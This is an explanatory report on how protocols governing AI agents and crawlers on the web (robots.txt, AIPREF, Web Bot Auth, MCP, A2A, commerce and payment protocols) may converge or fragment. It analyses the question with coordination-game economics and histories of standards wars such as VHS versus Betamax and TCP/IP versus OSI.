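# How protocols for AI agent interaction with the web will converge or fragment

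## What AI agents and websites need to agree on

A protocol is a shared set of rules for the messages that two programs exchange. A browser can open a page on any website because browsers and web servers both follow the protocol HTTP. AI companies now send other kinds of programs to those websites. A crawler fetches pages in bulk to fill a search index or train an AI model. An AI agent uses an AI model to take actions for a user, such as calling a service or buying a product. Both send their requests over HTTP, but HTTP does not settle whether a site's owner wants the visit, whose program is visiting, what the program may do there, or how it pays.

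Website owners and AI companies are working out most of the rules for AI agents on the web without a government in charge, much as the early internet's builders did. According to *Agent Protocols Tech Tree*, a guide from Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab, nobody could make those builders use the common protocols, but they had little choice if they wanted to reach everyone else. That pressure favours agreement, but a company also gains when others adopt the protocol it designed. Since 2024, companies have launched so many protocols that several now compete for the same job.

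### One purchase, step by step

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes an agent that places an urgent ingredient order for a restaurant. The example here starts a little earlier, when the restaurant is short of tomatoes and the agent first looks at a wholesaler's website.

The wholesaler may be happy for a buyer's agent to read its catalogue but unwilling to let an AI company copy the same pages into a training set. It needs a way to state this that a program can read. Such a statement is called a preference signal, and it records what the owner wants without blocking anything. The oldest is robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should leave alone. AIPREF, a group within the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core protocols, is now writing a vocabulary for AI uses such as training. The identity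 consultant Heather Flanagan notes that the group does not enforce preferences, authenticate crawlers or check whether anyone respected a publisher's wishes (Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*).

The wholesaler also wants to know who is asking. Crawlers send a name with each request, but any program can send any name. Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, would have crawlers and agents sign their requests cryptographically so that a site can check the name. The signature would show whose software made the request, but not whether the restaurant sent it or how much it may spend. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) counts this question of delegation among the least settled parts of the field. Site owners may not need all of this information. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after the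 IETF's November meeting, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what that means for the people behind them.

Next the agent checks stock. Calling the inventory system directly is more reliable than reading a web page. A function that an AI model can call in this way is a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server lists its tools, with the inputs each one takes and the outputs it returns, and any agent that supports MCP can call them. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as ending an N × M problem. If 20 agent products each need a custom adapter for 1,000 suppliers, programmers must write 20,000 adapters. With a common protocol, each product and each supplier implements it once, for a total of 1,020 implementations.

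The wholesaler may also have an agent. The restaurant's agent asks it for ten crates by noon, and it offers a different variety at a later hour. A single function call is a poor fit for this exchange. Agent2Agent (A2A) treats the request as a task with its own identifier, which can run for a long time, provide progress updates and pause when the wholesaler's agent needs an answer. The wholesaler's agent decides how to do the work and keeps its internal workings private. It publishes an Agent Card that lists its skills, address and security requirements so that other agents can contact it.

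The agent then has to pay. In Jones and Blount's example, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) structures the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides proof that somebody authorised the purchase.

In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a participant argues that conversation between a person and an agent doesn't need a standard and can stay specific to each product. But messages from agents to tools and to other agents need common rules, because they often pass between organisations.

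| Job | Protocol | What it does | Who started it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | robots.txt | Lists pages that crawlers should not fetch | Martijn Koster |
| Permission | AIPREF | States which AI uses of content a site accepts | IETF working group |
| Permission | TDMRep | Reserves rights over text and data mining | W3C community group |
| Identity | Web Bot Auth | Lets crawlers and agents sign their requests | Cloudflare, then an IETF working group |
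| Discovery | Agentic Resource Discovery | Helps agents find services | Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face |
| Tool access | MCP | Connects an agent to tools and data | Anthropic |
| Agent messages | A2A | Lets one agent give work to another | Google |
| Checkout | UCP | Structures a purchase | Google and Shopify |
| Checkout | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Structures a purchase | OpenAI and Stripe |
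| Payment proof | AP2 | Shows that a user authorised a payment | Google |

Discovery is probably more than a minor technical matter. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, observes that whoever controls how agents find services influences which services they find. She also distinguishes three unrelated protocols that share the initials ACP: the commerce protocol in the table, an IBM protocol for agent messages, and one that connects coding agents to editing software.

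Xiong and colleagues describe these protocols as complementary layers rather than competitors. Most of the group work at Microsoft, and Jones is a vice president of the foundation that hosts MCP and A2A, so both papers come from people with an interest in the protocols coexisting. The layered view still seems broadly right for MCP and A2A, since the restaurant's agent has a use for both, though Jones and Blount accept that a simple A2A skill could equally well be an MCP tool. It does not fit UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which two sets of companies built for the same job.

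### How robots.txt works

Much of the argument over permission concerns what to add to robots.txt. In 1993 and 1994, crawlers, then known as robots, often visited servers whose owners did not want them. Some overloaded servers with rapid requests. Others followed endless trees of generated pages or triggered scripts that had side effects, such as casting votes. Koster, a webmaster, proposed that each owner put one text file at a fixed address, which a robot could read before anything else.

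The robots mailing list reached consensus on the text on 30 June 1994. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994) states that no standards body backs it, no company owns it and nobody enforces it. Three days after the consensus, Koster told other web developers that most robots in operation already used it or soon would (Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*). The small number of people writing robots must have helped adoption move this quickly, since most of them had taken part in one discussion.

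Formal approval of robots.txt took far longer. *A Method for Web Robots Control* (Koster, 1996) was an IETF draft that expired in June 1997 without being approved. In 2019 Google, Koster and others submitted a new draft. By then about half a billion websites relied on the file, and developers had interpreted its gaps in different ways (Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification*, 2019). The IETF published the result in 2022 as RFC 9309 (RFC stands for "Request for Comments", the IETF's label for its published documents). Until then robots.txt had been a de facto standard, one that most parties use whether or not a standards body has approved it. Since 2022 it has also been a formal standard, one that a standards body has approved under its own procedure.

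The wholesaler's file might look like this:

```
User-Agent: *                      # every crawler without its own group
Disallow: /checkout/               # stay out of these pages
Allow: /checkout/delivery-times    # except this one

User-Agent: ExampleBot             # rules for one named crawler
Disallow: /                        # stay out of the whole site
Allow: /catalogue/                 # except the catalogue

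User-Agent: OtherBot
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A crawler follows the group that names it, or the asterisk group if none does. Within the group, the rule with the longest matching path applies. The address /catalogue/tomatoes matches both of ExampleBot's rules, but "/catalogue/" is longer than "/", so ExampleBot may fetch it. If an Allow and a Disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow Allow. Koster's 1994 text had no Allow line.

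OtherBot has its own group, so the asterisk group does not apply to it, and it may fetch the checkout pages that the owner meant to close to everyone.

RFC 9309 also covers cases that the older text left open. If robots.txt does not exist, a crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server fails, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. Crawlers should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours.

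Compliance with a website's robots.txt file is voluntary, and a crawler that ignores the file still receives the page. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309), by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Listing a private address in the file reveals where to look, and the document advises owners who need real protection to use a password or something similar.

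The file has two further limits that matter for AI. Its rules cover only fetching, so a site owner can't use them to allow indexing but forbid training. They also apply to crawlers, with search engines as the model case, and an agent that opens a single page at its user's request doesn't fit that description well. The standard lets crawlers interpret extra lines as long as these don't interfere with the original rules, and proposals for AI signals usually rely on such lines.

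### Who approves a standard

Three organisations host many of the live proposals, and approval means something different in each.

The IETF has no members, and anyone can join one of its working groups by subscribing to a mailing list. A group may work only on what its charter covers, and a steering group approves the charter. The chairs decide when the group has reached "rough consensus", which the IETF explains to newcomers as agreement among a very large majority of those who care, once the minority has explained itself and the group has addressed its points. Groups do not vote, and *Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) argues that voting would invite ballot stuffing because anyone can participate. Under the practice it describes, one sound objection that nobody has addressed can stop a proposal, but a weak one cannot, however many people repeat it.

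Their text is an individual Internet-Draft, the first stage of the IETF's standards process. Two people wrote it, it expires after six months, and it doesn't commit the IETF to anything. When a news story mentions "an IETF proposal", it may mean only a draft like this. A working group can adopt a draft, and after wide review the steering group can approve it for publication as an RFC.

At an IETF session in Vienna in July 2026, engineers from Nokia, Huawei, Cisco, Alibaba and other companies proposed a working group on agent communication. In non-binding shows of hands, attendees favoured forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38 (IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026)). While 137 were willing to write or review drafts, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. One participant asked what would move the MCP and A2A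 communities, which already handle such exchanges at scale, to rebuild on a new IETF layer, a question that a formal standard has to answer if it arrives late.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes standards for web pages. Its members are mostly companies and other organisations, each with one representative on its Advisory Committee. For a specification to become a W3C Recommendation, a working group must put it through public review and show that separate implementations work together, and the Advisory Committee must support it (W3C (2020)). A later revision of the process removed one stage but kept those requirements (W3C (2025)). Community groups run under separate rules and are easy to start. In November 2025, a message on the mailing list of the W3C's agent protocol group sought "1 more supporter" for another group (W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by thread*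 (2025)). A community group's report therefore carries the W3C's name without its members' endorsement.

The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit through which companies fund shared software projects. Its Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) now houses both MCP and A2A. Xiong and colleagues write that companies created the AAIF to keep agent software from splitting into incompatible vendor silos. Member companies fund it and sit on its governing board, which handles budgets and admits projects, while each project's maintainers decide what goes into the specification. No outside committee had to ratify the current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, even though it broke with earlier versions in several ways (Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*). This process is much faster than the IETF's, but it gives less of a say to people who neither maintain nor fund the project, such as the owners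 of ordinary websites.

### What convergence would look like

Three outcomes are possible for each job. Everyone may settle on one standard, as browsers and servers did with HTTP. Several standards may survive, linked by converters (software that lets users of one standard work with users of another) or by multi-homing, where a shop or an agent supports several rivals at once. Or the field may break into blocs that cannot work together, so that the restaurant's choice of agent limits which wholesalers it can buy from.

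The number of protocols is a poor guide to whether they will converge or fragment. Ten protocols for ten different jobs are not a sign of fragmentation, and two for the same job may be harmless if supporting both takes little work. The outcome can also differ by job. For example, tool access could have a single standard while shopping splits into blocs. One participant at the Vienna session suggested that what people call fragmentation could just as well be early experimentation.

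Claims that a protocol has already won need similar care, because they can rest on any of four measures. The weakest is specification, which means a stable text exists and perhaps some body has approved it. Deployment means websites or software products support the protocol. Actual use means real traffic runs over it. Compliance means the parties do what it requires. Robots.txt was deployed decades before it had a formal specification, and by then half a billion sites had it in place.

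Edwards compared agent protocols by package downloads, code activity and GitHub stars as of 19 November 2026, and found that the heavily announced ones were often not the widely used ones. He runs companies that sell identity technology, and he and his hosts promote decentralised identity. The finding is easier to trust because, by his own count, the most downloaded identity protocol was Web Bot Auth, which does not use decentralised identity. Downloads are still an imperfect measure of use, since a developer can install a package and never run it.

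Compliance is a far more important measure for some protocols than for others. If a server sends a malformed MCP message, the call fails and somebody fixes it, so nearly everyone who uses MCP complies with it, except for security precautions that a careless operator can skip unnoticed. If a crawler ignores a Disallow line in robots.txt, nothing fails and its operator still gets the page. The success of a preference signal is therefore better measured by the share of crawlers that obey it than by the number of sites that publish it.

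## How coordination games model the choice of a standard

A checkout protocol is worth little unless both shops and agents use it. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that each user of a standard gains when others use it too. Strong network effects turn the choice of a standard into a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the others' choice. Most of the theory dates from the 1980s, when economists had telephones, computers and video games in mind. It applies fairly well to the question of which protocol AI companies will share, but much less well to whether crawlers will respect websites' wishes, because a crawler can gain by ignoring a rule that everyone else follows.

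### Fighting over a standard or sharing one

*Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) distinguishes competition to establish a standard from more ordinary competition within a shared one. Two companies may both prefer to compete over the standard, both prefer to share one, or disagree.

Suppose Alder has designed checkout protocol A and Birch has designed protocol B, and each must choose one to support. (The companies and payoffs are invented, not taken from Besen and Farrell.) If they support different protocols, they compete until one wins the whole market, worth 20. Each has an even chance of winning and spends 4 competing, so each expects to earn 10 − 4 = 6. If they support the same protocol, its designer earns 5 and the other company earns 3. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

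| Both prefer to fight | Birch supports A | Birch supports B |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder supports A** | 5, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **Alder supports B** | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |

Alder earns more with standard A whatever Birch does, and Birch earns more with standard B whatever Alder does. Alder therefore adopts A and Birch adopts B, and both would reject a compromise offered by a standards body.

Now let the fight cost each company 8, so that each expects only 2 from it.

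| Both want to share, on different terms | Birch supports A | Birch supports B |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder supports A** | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Alder supports B** | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |

Both companies now prefer either shared protocol to a fight, but each wants that protocol to be its own. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes. It has two equilibria, or pairs of choices that neither company would change on its own. In one, both support A, and in the other, both support B. At an intermediate cost of fighting, such as 6.5, each company expects 3.5 from a fight. A coin toss between the protocols would give each an average of 4, but a company that gives way on its own gets only 3, so they fight anyway.

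*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes a general form of the battle of the sexes. Each company gets c if both choose the same standard, plus a bonus d if that standard is its favourite, and m if they choose different standards. If c exceeds m and the bonus is close to zero, the companies can agree on a standard by meeting. The bonus grows when a company holds patents on its design, has many existing users or is ahead in building products, and then both push hard for their own standard. If the companies choose without talking, a larger bonus makes them less likely to match. In the equilibrium where both pick at random, each supports its rival's standard with probability (c − m) / (2(c − m) + d). With c − m = 2, they match 50% of the time if there is no bonus and 32% of the time if the bonus is 6.

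In the remaining game, Alder already has most of the customers. Sharing a protocol would let Birch reach them.

| One wants to share, the other resists | Birch supports A | Birch supports B |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder supports A** | 5, 4 | 8, 1 |
| **Alder supports B** | 7, 1 | 5, 4 |

Birch always wants to match and Alder always wants to differ, so no pair of choices is stable. The outcome depends on whether Alder can keep Birch out. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Atari, which built a converter so that its console could play games written for Nintendo's. Nintendo stopped Atari by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip that Nintendo put in each new game.

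### The tipping threshold

A protocol usually has many possible users, each too small to affect the result alone. Suppose that A is worth a to a user even if nobody else has it, and B is worth b. Each standard also brings a network benefit of n times its share of users. If users expect A's share to be x, they compare

```
value of A = a + n·x
value of B = b + n·(1 − x)
```

They choose A when a + nx > b + n(1 − x). Collecting the terms in x gives 2nx > n − (a − b), and so

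```
x > 1/2 − (a − b) / (2n)
```

If a = 1, b = 3 and n = 10, the threshold is 1/2 + 2/20, or 60%. If people expect A to take 70%, A is worth 8 to them and B is worth 6, so everyone chooses A and gets 11. They would each get 13 if they had all chosen B, but a user who moves to B alone gets 3. Economists call it tipping when one standard's lead becomes large enough to make everyone else choose it.

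The better standard, B, is safe only if its advantage, b − a, exceeds the whole network benefit, n. The threshold is then above 100%, so users choose B even if they expect everyone else to choose A. A sponsor can also move the threshold by paying users. If A's owner pays each user 2 to adopt it, the two standards are equally attractive apart from the network benefit, and the threshold falls to 50%.

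Users also differ in what they need. A shop that sells boxed goods and one that takes long custom orders may want different protocols. Place users evenly along a line from 0 to 1, where those at 0 suit A best and those at 1 suit B best. A user at point θ loses tθ by choosing A and t(1 − θ) by choosing B, so t measures how strong these tastes are. The user who is indifferent satisfies

```
a + n·x − t·θ = b + n·(1 − x) − t·(1 − θ)
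```

Everyone below that point chooses A, so A's share x equals θ. Solving for x gives

```
x = 1/2 + (a − b) / (2(t − n))
```

If the standards are equally good, this is an even split. If a small extra share e of all users then moves to A, A's network advantage rises by 2ne, but A suits the next user along the line less well, by 2te. If n is larger than t, each gain for A draws in more users and the market tips to A; if t is larger, the movement dies out and both standards survive.

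When one standard is better, both survive only if t exceeds n by more than the quality gap. With the same numbers as before, either standard can take the whole market if t is below 8, only B can if t is between 8 and 12, and both survive if t is above 12. At t = 15, A keeps 30% of users. In the middle range, moderate differences in taste prevent everyone from settling on A, the worse standard, without splitting the market. The users B suits best will leave A even when everyone else is on it, and the rest follow.

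Some standards that look like rivals turn out to meet different needs. Farrell and Simcoe cite Bluetooth, which its designers meant for home networks. It lost that market to Wi-Fi but became the standard for headsets and keyboards. MCP and A2A may also meet different needs.

### Expectations and compatibility

The threshold depends on what users expect, but the derivation doesn't determine their expectations. In the model from Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), customers guess how many others will join each firm's network, the firms then decide how much to sell, and the result is an equilibrium only if the guesses were right. There can be several equilibria with the same costs and customers, so a firm may dominate simply because customers expect it to.

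Let M be the most that any customer would pay for a product with no network, and v(y) the extra value of a network with y customers. Katz and Shapiro show that one of two firms can have the market to itself if v(M) is at least M. An equilibrium in which both firms sell equal amounts also always exists. For example, if M = 4, v(y) = 3√y and production costs are zero, then v(M) = 6, so both kinds of equilibrium exist.

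| Products | Customers expect | Total sales | Profits | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible | One firm dominates | 5.5 | 30.5 and 0 | 15.3 |
| Incompatible | Two equal firms | 6.2 | 9.6 each | 19.1 |
| Compatible | One shared network | 8.5 | 18.0 each | 36.1 |

Two equal firms would both gain from compatibility. If one firm is dominant, it would lose 12.5 from compatibility and its excluded rival would gain 18. The rival could pay the dominant firm 15 to agree, which would leave both better off. Without such a payment, the dominant firm refuses.

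Katz and Shapiro find that the same pattern holds in general. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, and small firms tend to favour it. Even when firms can pay each other, they may pass up a full-compatibility agreement that would benefit society, because most of the gain goes to customers. Conversely, firms in only part of an industry may form an alliance that does more harm than good, because they ignore the losses of firms outside it. A coalition around an agent protocol that leaves out some large AI companies could have the same problem.

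Dominance can also hurt the dominant firm. Katz and Shapiro show that a sole seller can earn less than it would with a competitor, because customers don't believe its promise of low prices. They therefore expect a smaller network and pay less to join it. This is one reason for a company to give its protocol away. Farrell and Simcoe argue that a standards body lets a company commit to staying open, as when Xerox researchers gave away the networking protocol Ethernet. Companies that fear later charges or rule changes are then more willing to build on the protocol.

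### Lock-in and excess inertia

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled users who arrive one at a time and look at what earlier users chose. Each newcomer is equally likely to prefer A or B. Suppose that a user's own preference is worth 5 and that every adopter adds 0.5 to the value of a standard. Once A leads by more than 10 users, even newcomers who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. The same is true for B. Until one standard has such a lead, the gap changes like a running tally of coin tosses. Chance determines which standard eventually reaches a lead of 11, which takes 121 arrivals on average.

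Arthur concluded that an economy can lock itself into a technology that is not the best one, that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which technology will win, and that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily reverse the outcome. But in his model, no firm promotes its technology. In *When does the high quality firm drive compatibility?* (Garcia and Vergari, 2009), two firms of unequal quality choose their prices and their degree of compatibility. Customers who care a great deal about the network could gather on either product, but when the firms respond to that danger, customers gather on the better one as long as it stays better overall. Economists still dispute how often inferior standards have won in practice. Lock-in by chance is probably a greater danger for a protocol that nobody owns than for one with a rich sponsor.

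Using another model, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that users may stay on an old standard even when all of them would gain if all switched. Economists call this excess inertia. Suppose two companies each get 5 from the old standard and would each get 7 if both moved to a new one. A company that moves alone gets 2, and neither knows whether the other would follow. Moving first is worthwhile only if the chance q that the other follows satisfies 7q + 2(1 − q) > 5, which means q must exceed 60%. If each puts the chance at 50%, both stay where they are, although each would have followed the other. If one company likes the new standard enough to use it alone, it can start a bandwagon, and the hesitant company then joins.

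When users can only switch to a new standard gradually, the first to switch bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else, so adoption may be too slow. Adoption can also be too fast, stranding users who cannot leave the old standard.

Preference signals are at risk of excess inertia, because a publisher has little reason to adopt a new signal that no crawler reads, and a crawler's operator has little reason to read one that few sites publish. At the IETF's July session on agent communication, far more people offered to work on drafts than to implement the protocols. That fits a situation in which everyone is waiting for others to adopt first, though reviewing a draft is also much less work than implementing it.

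### Committees and markets

The two hesitant companies could tell each other what they want, but talking is harder when they disagree about which standard to choose. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compare two ways of settling such a disagreement. In a committee, companies negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, they don't talk, and they coordinate successfully if one company commits first and the others follow.

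Market competition can leave companies with incompatible standards, while committees can take a long time to agree. If two companies compete in a market and each commits to its own standard with probability 1/2 in every round, the contest ends after 1.3 rounds on average, but in one case out of three both commit at the same moment to incompatible standards. In a committee, each company holds out and hopes that the other will concede. If each concedes with probability 1/10 at any given meeting, they always agree in the end, but it takes more than five meetings on average.

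Farrell and Saloner find that the committee is slower but more likely to achieve coordination, and that it does better overall even after accounting for the delay. They also study a hybrid in which companies negotiate but any of them may commit on its own at any time. In their model, the hybrid does better than the committee, and it behaves more like a committee as coordination becomes more important relative to the conflict.

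Internet standards bodies already work in a partly hybrid way. Farrell and Simcoe read the IETF's informal motto, "rough consensus and running code", as an invitation to build before a committee has resolved every issue. Committees get slower as the stakes rise, and Simcoe found that delays at the IETF grew as the internet became a commercial platform. In a model Farrell and Simcoe describe, having a neutral outsider break the deadlock by imposing a standard is often better than letting the committee continue until it agrees, even though the outsider knows little about the technology.

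Van Wegberg (2003) argues that competition between standards coalitions can harm compatibility but also limit delaying tactics within each one. A company that can take its protocol to the IETF, the W3C or the Linux Foundation can leave a stalled group, and it can also choose the group most likely to approve it. None of these bodies can force anyone to use a standard. According to Farrell and Simcoe, approval mainly shows that members intend to adopt the standard, and it may shift everyone else's expectations.

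### Converters and multi-homing

Converters change the arithmetic of tipping. Garcia and Vergari measure a converter's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Call it k. A user of A then benefits from the other A users and, to the degree k, from the B users:

```
value of A = a + n·(x + k·(1 − x))
value of B = b + n·((1 − x) + k·x)
```

The difference between the two is a − b + n(1 − k)(2x − 1), which is the earlier comparison with n(1 − k) in place of n. A converter of quality 0.5 therefore halves the pull towards a single standard. With a = 1, b = 3 and n = 10, that converter raises the threshold for the worse standard from 60% to 70%. At k = 0.8 the threshold reaches 100%, and expectations alone can no longer make the worse standard win.

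Converters also make it easier for two standards to coexist. Without a converter, either A or B takes the whole market when tastes have strength t = 5. With a converter of quality 0.8, both stay in use, and A keeps about a sixth of users. A study of flash memory cards found that digital converters had weakened standards wars in that market, according to the Pitt Chronicle's *Technological Advances Are Creating Markets That Support Multiple Digital Standards*.

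A company can often build a converter without permission, whereas a common standard needs the agreement of everyone who will use it. Katz and Shapiro treat this as the main difference between the two. Because the company ignores the gain to customers and the loss to rivals, it may still build more or fewer converters than would be best for society. The company on the other side may also be able to block or degrade the converter. Garcia and Vergari therefore analyse one case in which either company can provide compatibility alone, and another in which each has a veto and the less willing one sets the quality. In both cases they find less compatibility than would be best for society.

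Converter quality is likely to be a particular problem for payments. A converter between two checkout protocols could pass on the price and the delivery address but lose the proof that a user authorised the purchase. Farrell and Simcoe note that converters work worst on heavily used interfaces, where speed and reliability matter most.

Multi-homing, or supporting both protocols, has a similar effect. A shop on B will add A if the customers it can reach only through A are worth more than h, the cost of supporting a second protocol. If a share s of customers use only A, this condition is n·s > h. As more customers' agents support both protocols, s falls and the shop has less reason to add A. Once all agents support both, every shop can reach every agent through either protocol, and the tipping threshold disappears.

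The total work therefore depends on which side supports both protocols. In the earlier example of 20 agent products and 1,000 suppliers, one common protocol took 1,020 implementations. With two protocols, the total is at least 2,020 if every supplier supports both, and 1,040 if the 20 agent products support both and each supplier picks one. In the second case, the second protocol provides variety for only about 2% more work. But some of the agent products may belong to companies that sponsor one of the protocols, and those companies can refuse to support the other to draw suppliers to their own.

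### Agreeing on a signal and obeying it

Agreeing on the format of a preference signal for crawlers is a coordination problem. If publishers write "no training" in one form and crawlers look for another, the crawlers miss it. Once a format is common, a crawler operator who wants to know what sites prefer gains nothing by looking for a different one.

Obeying the signal is a compliance problem, because an operator can gain by fetching the page anyway. Let g be that gain, p the probability that someone detects the violation and F the penalty if they do. A self-interested operator obeys when

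```
p·F ≥ g
```

Suppose a set of articles is worth $10,000 to an AI company and the penalty for taking it is $100,000. The company obeys only if the chance of detection is at least 10%. Better syntax does not change this unless it raises the chance of detection, p, or the penalty, F. A clear common format may do so indirectly, because the company can no longer plausibly claim that it misunderstood, and a court can more easily treat a clear statement as binding. For the same reason, a company that doesn't want to obey may resist agreement on the format, as Alder resisted sharing a protocol with Birch.

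Standards bodies have much less power to get rules obeyed than to get formats adopted. Farrell and Simcoe observe that these bodies generally lack enforcement power and rely on persuasion and network effects. Network effects put anyone who uses the wrong format at a disadvantage, but not anyone who breaks a rule.

The penalty can come from the website itself if the crawler needs to return. Suppose that continued access is worth w to the operator in each period, and that it values next period's income at a fraction δ of this period's. If the site detects a violation, it blocks the crawler for good. The operator then loses w in every later period, worth δw/(1 − δ) today, and that sum takes the place of F:

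```
p·δ·w / (1 − δ) ≥ g
```

With w = $1,000 a month, δ = 0.95 and p = 10%, the future is worth $19,000 and the operator will forgo a gain of up to $1,900. If δ is 0.5, it will forgo at most $100. A search engine has to keep revisiting pages, so its w is high. A company that wants one copy of an archive for training has little to lose once it has the copy. So the model predicts that, other things being equal, search crawlers will obey more reliably than training crawlers.

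A blocked operator may return under another name, which weakens the threat by lowering the effective penalty. The threat is not credible if blocking the crawler would hurt the site more than the violation does, for instance because the same crawler brings it visitors.

Compliance can still tip, because part of the penalty is damage to reputation, which is smaller when most others disobey too. If the penalty F equals 100 times the share of operators who obey, the chance p of being penalized is 10%, and the gain g from disobeying is 6, then obeying is worthwhile only while at least 60% of operators do it. This may help explain why robots.txt worked so well in 1994, when a violator was easy to identify and had colleagues to answer to.

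### What the models leave out

The tipping threshold assumes that every user is small. In the worked example, an AI company whose product handled more than 60% of purchases by agents could move the whole market to the worse standard by choosing it. The threshold also assumes that users care equally about everyone else's choice, but the restaurant cares which protocol its tomato wholesalers use and gains nothing from what airlines do. If x stands for the share among a user's own trading partners, different industries can settle on different standards and stay there.

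Standards in the models also never change. Real standards borrow from each other, and Farrell and Simcoe cite a war between two modem protocols that ended in a formal standard with elements of both. A company that chose MCP before the July 2026 specification faced a second, smaller decision about whether to move to it.

Katz and Shapiro measure social benefit as profits plus customers' gains. A publisher whose articles train a model may be neither a firm in the market nor a customer, so the sum omits its losses. The basic games also omit governments, although a regulator can impose a standard or penalize those who ignore a signal.

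Finally, the results depend on the strength of the network effect n and of tastes t, the size of the designer's bonus d, and the cost h of supporting a second protocol, all of which are hard to observe. The cost h is probably falling as AI models get better at writing software, which would favour coexistence. Farrell and Simcoe found little systematic evidence on how industries choose between committees, standards wars, dominant companies and converters, or on how well each one works.

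## What past standards wars and laboratory experiments show

Most of what economists know about how standards contests end comes from histories of individual wars and from games that volunteers play for money. The histories cover companies with a great deal at stake, but each war happened only once, so nobody can test whether it would have ended differently if the loser had launched a year earlier. Experimenters can run the same contest dozens of times, but usually with students and small sums. Like the models, this evidence is mainly about the choice of a shared standard, and much less about whether crawlers obey a preference signal.

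### Three wars that ended in one standard

Sony released its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and JVC followed with VHS in 1976. Neither machine could play the other's cassettes. In their 1992 history of the contest, Michael Cusumano, Yiorgos Mylonadis and Richard Rosenbloom found that Betamax made up most of the recorders produced until 1977, lost the lead in 1978 and declined in share from then on. Sony began selling VHS machines in 1988.

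JVC had recruited more manufacturers, including its parent company Matsushita, and its first cassettes ran for two hours against Betamax's one, so most films fitted on a single tape. Once shops began renting out films, they had reason to stock more titles in the format that more customers owned, which gave new buyers another reason to choose VHS. VHS benefited from both its longer playing time and a network effect, and the history alone can't show how much each contributed. It does show that being first was not enough. Betamax sales kept rising until 1985, seven years after it lost the lead, because the whole market was growing. An agent protocol's downloads could likewise rise while it was losing to a rival.

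The contest over how to connect computers of different makes took longer. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of network protocols that governments and large computer makers supported. The alternative was TCP/IP, which researchers developed with US Defense Department funding. The department's research network switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, and later that year the University of California, Berkeley included it in its version of the Unix operating system, which many universities used. ISO published OSI's overall design in 1984, when few working OSI products existed. From August 1990 US federal agencies had to specify OSI when they bought new network equipment. TCP/IP kept spreading anyway, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

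Governments supported both sides of the contest between TCP/IP and OSI, although people often describe it as engineers beating governments. The U.S. Defense Department funded TCP/IP software that people could use at once. A federal purchasing rule required agencies to buy OSI products, but it couldn't give them anyone to connect to. The IETF, whose protocols won that contest, could now face the same problem ISO had with OSI if it writes its own protocol for agent communication, because companies already use MCP and A2A.

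In 1998 the W3C, which maintained HTML, the language of web pages, decided to stop developing it and build a stricter successor, XHTML. The second version of XHTML would not have been compatible with existing pages, and browser makers did not want to break the web for their users. In June 2004 people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed the WHATWG to extend HTML while keeping old pages working. The W3C adopted the WHATWG's draft as a starting point in 2007 and abandoned XHTML 2 in 2009, but it then published its own HTML specification alongside the WHATWG's. The duplication ended in May 2019, when the W3C agreed to leave HTML to the WHATWG, whose steering group consists of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

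The browser makers prevailed because a feature does nothing if no browser supports it, even if a standards body has approved it. Website owners had little say over HTML once the browser makers had agreed among themselves. Agent protocols depend in the same way on the few companies that run widely used agents, and preference signals depend on the operators of the large crawlers.

### Two wars that left the market split

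In 1997 modem makers began selling two incompatible technologies for receiving data at up to 56 kilobits per second over a telephone line. US Robotics had X2, while Rockwell and Lucent had K56Flex. Customers got the full speed only if their internet provider had matching equipment, and most chose a provider they could reach with a local call. People in the industry expected providers to converge on one technology.

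Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman found in a 2006 study that an internet provider was less likely to adopt a modem technology the more of its competitors had already adopted it. In an invented example, a town has two providers and 200 customers, half with X2 modems and half with K56Flex. If both providers install X2, they compete for the same 100 fast connections, and the price falls until each earns, say, $3 a month from 50 people, or $150. If one installs X2 and the other K56Flex, each is the only fast provider for 100 people and might earn $6 a month from each of them, or $600. Modem owners would have been better off with one standard, but providers gained by splitting between the two.

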